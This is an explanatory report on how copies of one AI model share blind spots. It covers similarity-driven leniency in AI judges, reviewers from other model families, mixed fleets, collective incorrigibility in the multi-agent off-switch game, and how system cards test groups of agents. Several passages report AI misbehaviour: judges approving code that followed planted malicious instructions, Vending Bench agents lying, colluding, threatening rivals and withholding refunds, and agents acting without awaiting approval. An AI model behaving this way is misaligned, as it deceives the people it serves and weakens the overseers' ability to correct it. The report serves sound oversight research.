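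Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question when each samples its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies as these would agree if their answers were otherwise unrelated. For two models that each get 70% of four-option questions right, chance agreement is 52%, because both would be right 49% of the time and pick the same wrong option 3% of the time. If the models actually agree 76% of the time, their CAPA score is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. An older measure counted two models as agreeing whenever both were wrong, even if they gave different wrong answers.

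Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer the same questions twice, once by choosing from options and once in free text. Nine models then judged whether the free-text answers were right, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as right, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%).

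Goel and colleagues compare this to recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. At least some of it has a simpler explanation. A judge without an answer key has to rely on what it believes, so if it shares a model's mistake, it will mark the mistake as correct. For an overseer this may be worse than favouritism, because hiding who wrote the answer would not prevent it.

In the same study, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those in its group from other developers, and found that CAPA rose with accuracy. CAPA's baseline uses only average accuracy, so the objection that some questions are hard for every model applies here too, although similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the trend may have changed since.

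Similarity also matters when one model supervises another's training. In 12 pairings across 15 tasks, a larger model trained on a smaller one's answers improved more when the two had initially made different mistakes. A copy that labels training data for its own successor may therefore improve it less than a different model of equal skill would.

### Self-preference in newer studies

Favouritism is hard to tell from good judgement, because a judge may prefer its own family's answers when they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by comparing judges from four model families on the same candidates. The judges compared pairs of answers, never including their own. The table shows how often each family's answers won, with ties counting as half a win.

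| Family of the answers | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen | 62% | 54% |
| Gemma | 54% | 46% |
| Yi | 50% | 42% |

The Qwen judge favored Qwen's answers by only about 8 points compared with the other judges. It gave Qwen's answers 62% and the other families' answers 46% on average, but this 16-point gap overstates the bias because the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly. The bias seems to come largely from familiarity, because it shrank by 61% once Awuni and colleagues allowed for how predictable each judge found the text.

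The order of the answers often affected the verdict more than the model family did. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the judges changed their verdict in 55% of cases. All four families are now old, and the experiment compared models from the same family rather than identical copies.

Results for newer models vary. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found that five of six judges preferred their own answers. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5. In an earlier study by Pombal and colleagues, however, that model strongly favoured its own programming answers and marked down its own medical ones. An average across subjects can therefore hide a bias in each. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, judges built on leading models showed no strong tendency to pass answers from their own model families. An operator would have to measure the bias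 on the reviewer's own task.

### A copy with a fresh conversation

Some of a model's leniency toward its own actions comes from the context rather than the weights. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate their own actions, either in the original conversation or in a new one. The models were more lenient in the original conversation. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the files. In another, a model rated its own code patches. The chance that it rated a random working patch above a random failing one was 99% in a new conversation but 89% when it gave the rating in the same response as the patch.

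The leniency that Khullar and colleagues found depended on the code appearing as the model's own earlier turn, and longer reasoning did not reliably remove it. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference on its own. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), a study of ten more recent models, reports that such labels do bias judges, so it is safer to leave them out.

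This result is encouraging for operators who have only one model, because a copy that sees the work for the first time reviews it better than the agent that did it, even though both run on the same weights. But a new conversation won't help the model catch a violation that it wouldn't recognise in any context. The bias was also much weaker when models rated work by other models or people, so a test on a fixed set of such work will make self-review look better than it is.

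### Reviewers from another family

Anderson argues that monitors should always run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family. According to Anderson, using a different model is already usual, but using one from a different family is not. Besides sharing the agents' blind spots, a monitor that is also a copy may be misled by the same file in a shared codebase that misleads many of them, so the check would fail when it was most needed.

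There is a strong case for using a reviewer from a different model family, even if it is a worse reviewer. If one of the copies that miss 10% of violations is paired with a reviewer from another family that misses 20%, the number of violations that get past both depends on how many of the copy's misses the second reviewer catches.

| Second reviewer | Violations that both miss |
|---|---|
| Another copy | 6.2% |
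| Other family, misses 20% of the blind spot | 2.0% |
| Other family, misses half of the blind spot | 3.7% |
| Other family, misses all of the blind spot | 6.6% |

The weaker outside reviewer is the better partner unless it shares nearly all of the blind spot. If the operator can use only one reviewer, the copy is better at catching violations that a tester chose, since it misses 10% of them and the outsider misses 20%. But the outsider is the better choice if more than about 16% of the agents' real violations fall in the blind spot, assuming its own misses are unrelated to the blind spot.

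The value of using judges from different families therefore depends on how much their errors overlap, and Kohli's results are discouraging. The correlation between judges' errors was only 0.05 higher within families than across them. The three most similar pairs were Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek, all from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, compared with 2.2 for the full panel, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. The gap between same-family and different-family correlations was larger, at 0.11, on a second task, in which judges chose the better of two answers.

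Adding a judge can also make a vote worse. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, and six of the nine possible removals helped. On two other sets of questions, the best judge alone beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though identifying the best judge requires some known correct answers. Apart from one unstable method, more elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. When any reviewer can raise the alarm, a weak one can't outvote a strong one, but independent reviewers raise more false alarms in total. If each of five reviewers wrongly flags 1% of innocent actions, independent reviewers together flag 4.9%, while copies that make the same errors flag little more than 1%.

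This is a reason to choose reviewers by measuring how often they miss the same problems rather than by brand, but not a reason to use a copy when an equally good reviewer from another family is available. Gradient Institute also recommends human review and rule-based checks, which are less likely to share a language model's blind spots. For instance, a program that runs the tests before code is merged doesn't need to judge whether skipping them was justified.

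### Uniform and mixed fleets

An operator could also run the agents on several models, which would make total failure rarer but partial failure more common. Suppose 100 agents do a job, and each model has a 1% chance per year of a flaw that makes all its copies fail. With one model, there is a 1% chance of losing all 100 agents. With five models running 20 agents each, and unrelated flaws, the chance of losing all 100 is one in ten billion, but the chance of losing at least 20 is 4.9%. The expected loss is one agent per year either way.

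Whether a mixed fleet is an improvement depends on the job. It is better for a hospital that can manage with 80 scheduling agents but not with none. But if all the agents hold the same secret and one leak is enough to expose it, the mixed fleet is about five times as likely to leak it. The simulated towns described earlier resemble the hospital case, since each single-model town ended with all ten agents alive or none, and the mixed town ended with three.

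Copies of one model are easier to test than a mixed population. A fleet of ten copies has only one composition, but there are 1,001 ways to fill ten places from five models, and an update to any of the five makes earlier tests less informative. Copies are also easier to correct because one change to the model or to shared instructions reaches all of them, though any mistake in the change reaches them all too. An operator who has learned how one copy responds to a situation also knows a good deal about how the others will respond, provided their contexts are similar.

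Mixing models has drawbacks besides the testing it requires. Agents on different models may block one another's proposals or fail to agree on a convention, as happened in one group whose members kept using two different words. Copies of the same model can also come into conflict, as Anthropic's did when they had incompatible tasks and sabotaged one another. Avoiding contradictory instructions therefore probably prevents more conflict than using a single model does.

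Operators can get some variety from copies by organising them differently. Anthropic had copies of Claude Mythos Preview search 15 software projects for security flaws. In one arrangement, 45 agents shared a forum and chose where to look. In the other, agents worked alone on assigned sections of the code. The forum group found 266 flaws and the lone agents found 21, but the forum group used about four times as much text. Twelve flaws appeared in both sets, so the lone agents found nine that the much larger group had missed. For a search like this, giving some copies a different assignment may be cheaper than buying another model, but it won't help find flaws that the model can't recognise.

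### How concentrated deployments are

How much this matters in practice depends on how many deployed agents share a model, and nobody seems to have published good figures. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than those in its test groups but gives no estimate.

Market shares alone would not show how often agents under the same overseer share a model. If ten equal firms each ran all their agents on a model that no other firm used, two agents picked at random from the whole market would share a model only 10% of the time, but two agents at the same firm always would. A regulator would see a diverse market, while each firm's own overseers would face a single-model population. If every firm instead ran an equal mixture of the same ten models, both figures would be 10%, and a flaw in one model would affect a tenth of the agents at every firm instead of all the agents at one. Useful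 statistics would have to include both figures and a measure of how similar the models are, since models sold under different names can behave almost identically.

### Why testing one agent does not certify a group

Developers mostly test agents one at a time, but a group of copies may be less safe than the single agent that passed. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people stop or correct it. Corrigibility in each agent alone doesn't guarantee it in the group.

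Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a single agent that can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or shut itself off. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the human would value its action at 10 and a 40% chance that the value would be −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth 6, because the human will allow the action only if it is good. An agent that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to wait.

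Agrawal and colleagues then imagine two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system's payoff depends on what the other one does:

| | Other acts | Other waits | Other shuts off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System acts** | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **System waits** | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| **System shuts off** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test of one system alone corresponds to the last column, where waiting is best. Waiting is also best if the other system waits, but acting is better if the other acts, so there are two stable outcomes, one where both wait and one where both act without approval. Leaving aside the chance that the other shuts off, each system waits only if it thinks the chance that the other will wait is above one third. Waiting for approval is then like the norm of cooperation in Bicchieri's account, which people follow only while they expect enough others to follow it. Running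 both systems on one model would make them more likely to make the same choice, but that choice could be either to wait or to act.

Agents with identical interests and beliefs can fail in the same way as the two rival countries. In the paper's main model, everyone receives the same payoff and the human sometimes decides wrongly. With one choice of settings, an agent on its own waits if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose two agents each expect each action to be worth 0.4 by itself, and doing both brings an extra 0.15. Either agent would wait if it were alone, because 0.4 is within that range. But an agent that expects the other to act expects its own action to add 0.55, so it acts too.

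Agrawal and colleagues also prove that, for any number of agents, the problem disappears when the combined value of the actions is the sum of their separate values. It would also disappear if the human never erred, since waiting could then never turn out worse. Neither condition is safe to assume, because real agents' actions often help or hinder one another and people make mistakes. The proof shows that collective incorrigibility is possible, not that it is common. It mostly concerns two idealised agents, and the researchers leave open whether larger groups do better or worse.

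Experiments with language models also show that a group's behaviour can't be inferred from one agent's. When Anthropic had swarms of copies build a game together, the share of proposed code changes that they merged fell as the swarm grew from 10 agents to 80, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. A test with only 10 copies would therefore have overestimated the share merged by 80. Anderson cites work by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of agents often behaved less ethically than the same model on its own.

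### Group tests in system cards

Developers report their tests of a new model in a system card. In August 2026, Anderson wrote that system cards contained only one multi-agent test, Vending Bench Arena, besides some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, published in July, has sections under capabilities on groups of agents that search the web and write programs. No heading in its alignment assessment mentions groups.

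Anderson's list omits Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, which also covers teams of agents. According to Natural 20's newsletter *mythos 5 just got released*, a main agent with helpers working in parallel scored 93.3% on a web-search test, more than any single agent. But this test, too, measures how much a team can do, not whether its members follow the rules.

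In Vending Bench Arena, agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Anderson reports that Claude agents lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out of Opus 4.8. Similar behaviour returned in Opus 5, which set a record in a vending simulation while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

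A contest between businesses can bring out cheating and collusion, but it doesn't test whether cooperating copies will report violations in their team's work, which is what their overseer most needs to know. A developer could test this by planting a violation in a team's shared work, having copies review it, and counting how often they report it. Repeating the test with reviewers from another model family, and with teams as large as the ones customers will run, would show how much the shared model matters.
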